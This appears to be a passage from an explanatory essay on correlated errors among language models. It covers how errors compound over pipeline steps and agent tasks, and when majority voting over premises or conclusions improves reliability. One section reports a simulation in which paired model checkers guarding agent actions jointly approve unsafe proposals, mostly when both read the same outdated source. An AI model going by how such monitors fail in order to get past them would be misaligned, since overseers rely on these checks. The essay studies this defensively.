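The worry about shared mistakes is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority output is taken as the result. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more cases and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

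Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, while their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were simple misconceptions. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 of the cases where the second did. But a shared misconception didn't always make programs fail on the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of their programs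 fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight cases.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

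### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in answers that two public leaderboards had already collected, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other (Helm) by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

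| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

The Helm questions have three wrong options each, so two random wrong answers match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance matches are much rarer.

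Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how agreement varies with each feature of a pair of models when the other features stay fixed. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and the same increase in both models' accuracy about 5. The size of each effect depends on the dataset, but in both datasets the more accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

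These features explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. In one unexplained case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may more often choose wrong answers that are closer to correct. A mistake in the answer key would also increase agreement, since two models that both answered correctly would be counted as making the same error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline based on how often other models' wrong answers to the same questions match.

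Kim and colleagues' measure has a bigger limitation for a conjunction. It includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. Two models could rarely fail together and still score 100% if they chose the same wrong option each time they did.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Counting all agreement, on right and wrong answers alike, has the opposite problem. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

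CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models of a given accuracy would give the same answer if they were independent. For two models at 90% on questions with four options, both are right 81% of the time. Both are wrong 1% of the time, and they pick the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, which brings chance agreement to 81.3%. If the models give the same answer to 88% of the questions, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so a model that gives A a slightly higher probability than B counts as close to one that gives B a slightly higher probability than A.

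Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues had found. The two results aren't fully independent because both teams used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, but Kim and colleagues also saw the pattern on HELM.

### Measurements on newer models

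Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between two models being wrong, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer. This is closer to the quantity needed to calculate the probability of a conjunction. Among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation averaged 0.38 on a hard multiple-choice test and 0.46 on an easier mixture. On the hard test, it was almost the same for two models from the same developer (0.40) as for two from different developers (0.38). Using different models did reduce the correlation, from 0.80 between repeated answers from one model to 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

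Whether models fail on the same questions also depends on the format. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Every model got the same 10 questions wrong without options, but at least one model got each question right with them. Options allow lucky guesses, and in a large group at least one model usually guesses right.

Open-ended questions can produce more joint failures than multiple-choice questions but fewer identical wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed multiple-choice questions on the subject chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) covers an open-ended task, turning programming problems into formal specifications. Two wrong specifications in the same formal language had the same meaning in about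 25% of pairs on one benchmark and 10% on another. For specifications in different languages, the figures were 22% and 6%. A conjunction fails whenever a premise is wrong, whether or not the models gave the same wrong answer, so figures such as 87% have little bearing on it.

In forecasting, the reported correlations are higher still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may come from how error is measured. A forecast's error is its distance from the outcome, which is the same for all three models, so if they all reasonably give 20% to an event that then happens, they all have a large error.

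A small experiment suggests the opposite. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages and list the hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. On the seven chemicals with more than one warning, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 7 of 69 runs, and a small Qwen model failed on 30 of 70. If the failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together about three times, but they never did.

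This is weaker evidence than 70 separate tests would give, because all of Gemini's failures came from one chemical and all of Qwen's from three others. If chance alone had decided which chemicals each model failed on, the probability of no overlap would still have been 4 in 7. The result shows that different models don't always fail on the same cases, but it can't show that their errors are independent in general.

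### Hard questions are enough

Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common except the questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are hard, and each model gets 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones wrong, with independent errors on any given question. Both models are then wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 12.25% of the hard ones, or 6.25% of all questions. Each model is wrong on 20% of all questions, so if their errors were uncorrelated across the whole set, both would be wrong on only 4%. The correlation between their errors is 0.14.

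In general, let e be the chance that a model gets a particular question wrong. If e is the same for both models but varies from question to question, then

Pr(both wrong) = (mean of e)² + variance of e.

The variance here is 0.15², or 0.0225, which is exactly the gap between 4% and 6.25%.

This makes correlations hard to interpret. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied the automatic checkers that mark a model's answers to maths problems during training. A small Qwen model answered each of 24,998 problems eight times, and the checker's errors within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53. Xin points out that pooling easy and hard problems can produce such a correlation even if the errors on each problem are independent, and doesn't try to separate this effect from real dependence between errors on the same problem.

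In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that programs from twelve models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts, but that prediction treats all tests as equally hard. They therefore analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, which removes some, but not all, of the difference in difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why better models are more alike, though it may still explain a good part of why models fail together.

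In a pipeline, one question can be harder than another without making their errors correlated. Suppose the tax question is harder than the registration question for every firm, and the pipeline gets 80% of the tax premises and 99% of the registration premises right. The errors can still be independent, and if they are, the probability that both premises are right is the product, 79%. Difficulty makes the premises fail together only when it varies from firm to firm, as with the tidy and untidy records described earlier. Chen's 0.38 reflects differences between exam questions that may have no counterpart among the firms, so it may not apply to two grant premises.

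### One model answering different questions

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested directly whether a model's errors on different questions are related. He put the same set of questions to a model between 30 and 100 times and looked for groups of questions that the model got right on the same passes and wrong on the same passes. He detected none in twelve such runs with separate randomness for every answer.

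Groups did appear when the questions in a pass shared something. In one run, all the questions in a pass used the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. A draw that favoured the letter B on one question then favoured B on others too. In two more runs, every question in a pass came with the same five worked examples. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the examples, so changing the examples changed many answers at once. A pipeline that uses the same examples for all its subquestions could create the same kind of dependence.

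The twelve clean runs are encouraging for pipelines, but the test could have missed dependence among a few questions. In simulations, Ali's test would reliably detect a very weak dependence spread over 173 questions. It would detect one confined to nine questions, which is closer to the size of many pipelines, at most a quarter of the time. The models were also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while current leading models are much larger.

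Ali's runs also have a more basic limit, which is that they repeat fixed questions and so detect only errors that vary from run to run. If a model misreads one firm's accounts in the same way every time, several premises about that firm will be wrong together, but the runs will show no variation. The runs therefore support independence only for the random part of a model's errors.

Ali looked for that lasting part by comparing 24 models on 500 questions. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, it should fail every question that needs it, so those questions should be right or wrong together across models. After allowing for overall skill, the strongest pattern he found was a preference for certain answer letters. It came mostly from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so did well whenever "A" was correct. When Ali rotated the options and counted a question as correct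 only if the model got it right in every order, a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models.

There is surprisingly little direct evidence that gaps in one model's knowledge make different subanswers fail together. One reason may be that the test often misses such patterns. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as overall ability only about a fifth of the time. Using one model for every subquestion may still be risky, but we can't tell how risky from the high correlations between its repeated answers to a single question.

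### Shared sources, misreadings and inputs

A shared source of information is a better-documented cause of shared mistakes. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that propose actions such as restarting a job or changing access rights. Two model calls check each proposal, and it goes ahead only if both approve. Zheng and colleagues varied whether the second call used a different model, a different source of evidence, or both. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both calls approved.

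| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74% | 33% |
| Different model | 63% | 23% |

Changing the source cut joint approval of unsafe actions by 41 percentage points, while changing the model cut it by 11. The difference was largest when the shared source was out of date. Two different models then jointly approved 82% of unsafe proposals if both read that source, but only 7% if one read an independent copy. When every source was degraded, they still jointly approved 41% with an independent copy.

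Zheng and colleagues built these faults into the simulation, so the numbers don't measure how often shared sources fail in practice. The checkers were also small models, and a follow-up on financial tables didn't reproduce the effect. The independent table didn't help either checker there. One rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more unsafe answers with the independent table (20%) than with the corrupted one (17%).

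Both calls in this experiment judged the same proposal, but the same mechanism can affect calls that do different tasks. If a company register is out of date, a call that looks up the headcount and a call that looks up the address can both return wrong answers. The register mix-up in the previous section is a failure of this type, and using five different models would not prevent it.

A misreading of the task can spread in a similar way. If the model call that splits up the grant question interprets "the firm" as the parent company, the headcount, turnover and tax premises can all be about the wrong business. Ron and colleagues traced many of their agents' joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, and the same few bugs recurred across agents and programming languages. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults in their experiment to gaps in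 the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

These are mainly comparisons between programs, but each program also has to work out fifteen launch conditions and combine them into one decision, much like a pipeline. When a programmer made the same mistake in two similar conditions, Knight and Leveson counted it as two faults. In a pipeline, those would be two wrong subanswers with one cause.

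Finally, when one subanswer becomes the input to another, a mistake in the first can make the second wrong too, as with the wrong musician in the Greyhound example. Tunctürk and colleagues note that copying the last agent in a chain can't remove an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. They infer this from the system's structure. Their experiment didn't measure it, because they gave all three models the same saved pages. The gap that Lin and colleagues measured in household agents is consistent with errors carrying over from step to step, but it isn't enough to show that they caused it.

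This kind of dependence affects which accuracy figure a designer should use. Suppose the first call is right 90% of the time, and the second is right 95% of the time when its input is correct and 10% of the time when it isn't. The probability that both are right is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If the designer measures the second call inside the running pipeline, its overall accuracy will be 86.5%. Multiplying that by 90% gives only 78%, because it counts the first call's mistakes twice. Testing the second call on inputs known to be correct gives 95%, the conditional probability that the chain rule requires.

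## Does accuracy fall exponentially with the number of steps?

The chain rule becomes very simple if every step has the same chance of failing, given that all the earlier steps went right. If that chance is e, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized this formula as an argument against today's language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the ones before it. LeCun argued that if each token has a chance e of leaving the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with its length. Training can lower e but can't remove it. He told a seminar in September 2025 that such models "are doomed", as the news site PPC Land reported. But in a 2024 interview he acknowledged that the argument relies on a strong assumption,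 that errors are independent, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time, and the chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

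| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The table gives some reason for optimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the length of tasks AI agents can complete could double every seven months while their accuracy on short tasks barely changed.

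Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names three assumptions behind the formula: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from an error. The formula also assumes that every step is necessary. It doesn't need full independence, however. By the chain rule, it holds as long as each step has the same chance of failing when all earlier steps were correct.

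### A model that reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues used a task with trivial steps to test whether the error rate stays constant. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total, so it needs no plan or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far higher than first-turn accuracy suggested. The models were also nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them, but they made errors when they had to keep track of the total while doing both.

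To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The more errors they put into the history, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but still self-conditioned.

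Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the history were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because their training rewards success at the task, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they start each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the history also helped models without thinking, but telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

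Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three models date from 2025. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, its result corresponds to only about 1 error per 10,000 steps.

Self-conditioning can't explain why flawless runs become rare as length increases, because a flawless run contains no mistakes for the model to imitate, but the harm done by length itself can. Self-conditioning does cause the double counting described earlier, so multiplying turn accuracies measured over all runs underestimates the share of flawless runs.

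Self-conditioning does the most harm in tasks where the agent could still correct its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent tests with more realistic tasks for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They found something similar to self-conditioning in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

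### A few decisive steps

A pipeline can prevent self-conditioning by running each step in a separate call that doesn't include the earlier answers. Whether accuracy then falls exponentially depends on how the errors are spread over the steps.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens hardly matter. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context or could change a model's decision, and call these the key tokens. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens with error rate a, and the others have a much lower error rate b, then

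Pr(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a is 1% and b is zero. An answer of 100 tokens, 10 of them key tokens, is then correct 90% of the time. If a 10,000-token answer has 1,000 key tokens, it is correct 0.004% of the time. If the number of key tokens grows only with the square root of the length, the longer answer has 100 of them and is correct 37% of the time. If the number stays at 10, the longer answer is correct 90% of the time, the same as the shorter one.

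Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than n, but they describe their model as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark. Their main evidence, that key tokens make up 5% to 10% of text, doesn't show that k grows more slowly. If that share is stable, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, and accuracy still falls exponentially, though at a slower rate. The argument is more useful for deciding what to count. A subanswer about tax debt may have hundreds of tokens but only one decision that matters, so a pipeline's n should be its number of premises.

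Concentrating the errors in a few steps doesn't by itself make a chain more accurate. A 100-step chain with an average error rate of 1% per step succeeds 37% of the time if every step has the same error rate, but only 25% of the time if two steps each fail half the time and the others never fail. If one step always fails and the others never do, the chain never succeeds.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They asked each model for every move in a separate call, giving it only the winning strategy and the current position. This usually worked better than letting the model write many moves at once, but no later call could detect a mistake. The models were almost always right on most moves, but on a few, o4-mini (with 12 or more pieces a side) and GPT-5.2 (with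 15) were wrong more than half the time. Asking several times and taking a vote can't correct a move that the model usually gets wrong. In another puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move.

With isolated calls, GPT-5.2 solved the 14-piece puzzle, which takes 224 moves, in 36% of runs, but never solved the 13-piece puzzle, which takes only 195. No formula that depends only on the number of steps can give that result.

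### Getting back on track

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy lets the model look ahead. When several isolated calls give different moves, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and a vote over these sequences decides the move. A bad move often leads to a contradiction soon afterwards, so the model can revise it before it becomes final. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every run with 13 to 16 pieces and 80% of runs with 17, a size it never solved with isolated calls alone.

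Agents can also undo errors. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of knocking an on-track agent off track, and an off-track agent has a 10% chance per step of getting back. The agent's chance of being on track levels off at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or 91%, by step 100. Without recovery, it would be 37% at that point. Miranda proposes to test whether this model or the exponential one fits real systems better, but has not yet reported results.

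Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from errors. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, read samples of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A GPT-4 agent from 2023 tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while a later model was much more likely to change its approach.

LeCun's argument can allow for recovery if e is the chance of an error from which the model can't recover. But e is then no longer the rate of visible slips, because it excludes slips that the model later corrects and mistakes in steps that the answer can do without. In the telephone survey, for example, "at least 600 are Democrats" could still hold despite 29 false reports. One can't measure e in this sense by checking steps one at a time.

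### Do agents have a half-life?

METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long a human expert needs for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is then

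S(t) = 0.5^(t/T),

and T works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them necessary, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise, to the third that a constant failure rate predicts. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so agents failed short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts. Some of that gap may come from measurement, because errors in the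 human times tend to push the 80% horizon down (METR, 2026).

Humans departed further from the exponential. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave 0.4% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepts a new analysis that raises t/T to a power k so that the failure rate can change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

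| Task length | Success at a constant rate | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| one quarter | 84% | 74% |
| equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% |

On these figures, the exponential overestimates accuracy on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. It puts the 99% horizon at a seventieth of the 50% horizon, while the new figures put it at less than a thousandth. Ord warns that METR's own curve fits about as well and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the new estimate, so nobody really knows how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

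However, a success curve can also flatten with length because some tasks are harder than others, so the flattening doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of four hours. Agents then succeed on 28% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, squaring that figure would give the success rate for eight-hour tasks, 8%. The actual rate is 13%, because most of the successes come from the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and tasks of equal length do differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had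 mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If every task has its own constant failure rate, then succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If agents become less likely to fail as they go, the two-hour task is easier, because its second hour is less risky than the first hour of a new run. Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's data that any model becomes less likely to fail as it goes. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the longer task was harder, which suggests a rising failure rate.

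That result depends on the assumption that short and long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard ones, which can't be confirmed from the data. In METR's newer dataset, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had completed while being timed. Difficulty might also grow faster than human time from one task to the next, even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell whether the failure rate changes during a task or only between tasks.

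The time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For newer models, estimates for long tasks are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

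### Predicting a longer pipeline

Time horizons don't apply directly to something like the grant pipeline. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up, and five lookups in five model calls can be split up in the same way. The exponential model is most accurate for this kind of work, provided that the premises are about equally hard, draw on different sources and are all necessary, and that nothing checks them afterwards.

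Suppose a pipeline with five premises is right 90% of the time. The exponential formula predicts that with 50 premises it would be right 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If all the errors come from pulling the wrong firm's register entry, and the new premises use the same entry, accuracy stays at 90%, so the formula is far too pessimistic. If one of the new premises is a question that the model gets wrong half the time, and the rest are like the old ones, accuracy falls to about 18%.

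A trial with ten premises should succeed 81% of the time in one of the first two cases and 90% in the other, so it would help to tell them apart. It would reveal the hard premise only if that premise were among the ten, so the designer also has to test each new kind of question separately.

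## Does putting several agents on each premise make the conclusion more reliable?

A designer who doesn't want to rely on one model call can have several agents check each premise and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents each check two of the grant conditions.

| | Fewer than 250 employees | No tax debt | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
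| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars, who described it in courts with several judges, call it the doctrinal paradox.

Changing how the votes are counted doesn't remove the problem. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, recount a theorem that Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002. For questions linked in this way, no rule that treats all agents alike and decides every statement by the same test on the votes for that statement alone can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. The theorem doesn't apply to the premise-based procedure (premise voting) because this procedure derives the conclusion from the premises instead of putting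 it to a vote. In the table, premise voting gives "yes", while the conclusion-based procedure (conclusion voting) gives "no".

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The usual argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. If an odd number of agents err independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows. When each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%, and the majority of eleven is right with probability 92%. If each agent is right less than half the time, voting makes the answer less reliable, so when three agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

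Now suppose three such agents judge two premises, each agent has a 0.7 chance of being right on each premise, and all errors are independent. If both premises are true, premise voting reaches the right conclusion only when a majority is right on each premise, which has a probability of 0.784², or about 0.61. Under conclusion voting, an agent votes "yes" only if it accepts both premises, which has a probability of 0.49. The probability that a majority of the three votes "yes" is also about 0.49.

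If exactly one premise is true, the right answer is "no". Premise voting fails only if majorities accept both the true premise and the false one, and the probability of that is 0.784 × 0.216, or 0.17. A single agent accepts both with probability 0.21, and the probability that at least two of three agents each accept both is 0.11.

| Premises that are true | One agent right | Premise voting right | Conclusion voting right |
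|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Exactly one | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With three agents and two premises, the two methods disagree only when one agent accepts both premises and the other two each reject a different one, as in the opening table. This pattern has a probability of 0.130 if both premises are true and 0.056 if exactly one is, a ratio of 7 to 3. The pattern is therefore evidence for "yes", and premise voting uses that evidence.

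Whether that is enough depends on how common and serious each kind of mistake is. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, analyse this using signal detection, which separates false alarms from missed signals. They assess false "yes" answers in the worst case, where exactly one premise is false. If a false "yes" and a false "no" have equal weight, premise voting is better for every group size and every accuracy above one half. With three agents, conclusion voting becomes better once a false "yes" carries a share of the total weight greater than the agents' accuracy. If the agents' accuracy is 0.7 and both mistakes are equally serious, that happens when one of the premises is false in more than 70% of cases.

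The case for premise voting gets stronger as the number of agents grows. With three agents who are each right 75% of the time, conclusion voting becomes the better method only once a false "yes" is three times as bad as a false "no". With eleven such agents, a false "yes" must be about eleven times as bad.

Adding agents can make conclusion voting less reliable. When both premises are true, an agent with 0.7 accuracy on each premise votes "yes" on the conclusion slightly less than half the time, so by the jury theorem a larger group is more likely to get the conclusion wrong. With eleven agents, conclusion voting is right 47% of the time and premise voting 85%. Alabert and Farré cite a result of List's for very large groups when both premises are true. The two methods almost always disagree if each agent's accuracy per premise is below √0.5, or about 0.71, and almost always agree if it is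 above that level.

The threshold rises with the number of premises, because an agent has to get all of them right to vote correctly. It is 0.87 for five premises and 0.97 for twenty. The grant pipeline's agents, at 0.9, only just pass the threshold for five. If the firm meets all five conditions, one agent reaches the right conclusion 59% of the time, and three agents voting on the conclusion are right 63% of the time. Three agents voting on each premise get each one right 97.2% of the time, so they reach the right conclusion 87% of the time (0.972⁵).

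A correct "no" can also rest on the wrong reason. If the firm has 260 employees and no tax debt, an agent that gets both facts wrong will still reject the application, and the manufacturer may go looking for a tax debt that doesn't exist. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2006 that premise voting is always more likely to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons, although conclusion voting is sometimes more likely to reach the right conclusion at all. If most agents are right about both premises, the majority on each premise must be right. But the majority on each premise can be right even when most agents are wrong about at least one, as the opening table shows if both premises are true. In the 0.7 example, premise voting gets both premises right with a probability of 0.61, whichever of them are true, while the probability that most agents get both right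 is only 0.49. This favours premise voting in any pipeline whose subanswers someone will read or use again.

### Agents that fail together

All these figures assume that the agents err independently, but language models share many of their errors, as an earlier section described. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Suppose instead that in 8% of cases all three read the same outdated page and are wrong, while each is still right 90% of the time overall. In the other 92% of cases, each agent is right 97.8% of the time and the majority is right 99.9% of the time. Across all cases, the majority is then right 91.9% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise this above 92%.

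A standard formula gives the general limit. Let n agents each make an estimate whose error has variance v (the average squared distance from its mean), and let any two errors have correlation ρ. This is the equal-correlation model that Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use for agents that share failures. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

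v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The part divided by n shrinks toward zero as the group grows, but ρv remains. However large the group, its average is no more reliable than the average of 1/ρ independent estimates. Chen found a correlation of 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy, which puts the limit at 2.4 independent estimates. For repeated answers from one model, Chen's figure is 0.80, which lowers the limit to 1.25. The formula applies to averages, such as a mean probability or the share of agents who are right. It doesn't determine the accuracy of a majority, which also depends on whether the errors fall on a few questions that every agent gets wrong or on many that divide the group.

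Dependence among the agents on one premise therefore lowers reliability, though dependence among the premises can raise it for a conjunction, as the register mix-up showed. The next table combines both kinds of dependence for the grant pipeline. Each agent is right 90% of the time on each of the five premises, all five conditions hold, and each shared failure happens in 8% of cases.

| What fails together | One agent per premise | Three agents per premise |
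|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 87% |
| The agents on one premise, separately for each premise | 59% | 65% |
| All agents on all premises | 82% | 91% |
| Each agent's own five subanswers, separately for each agent | 82% | 94% |

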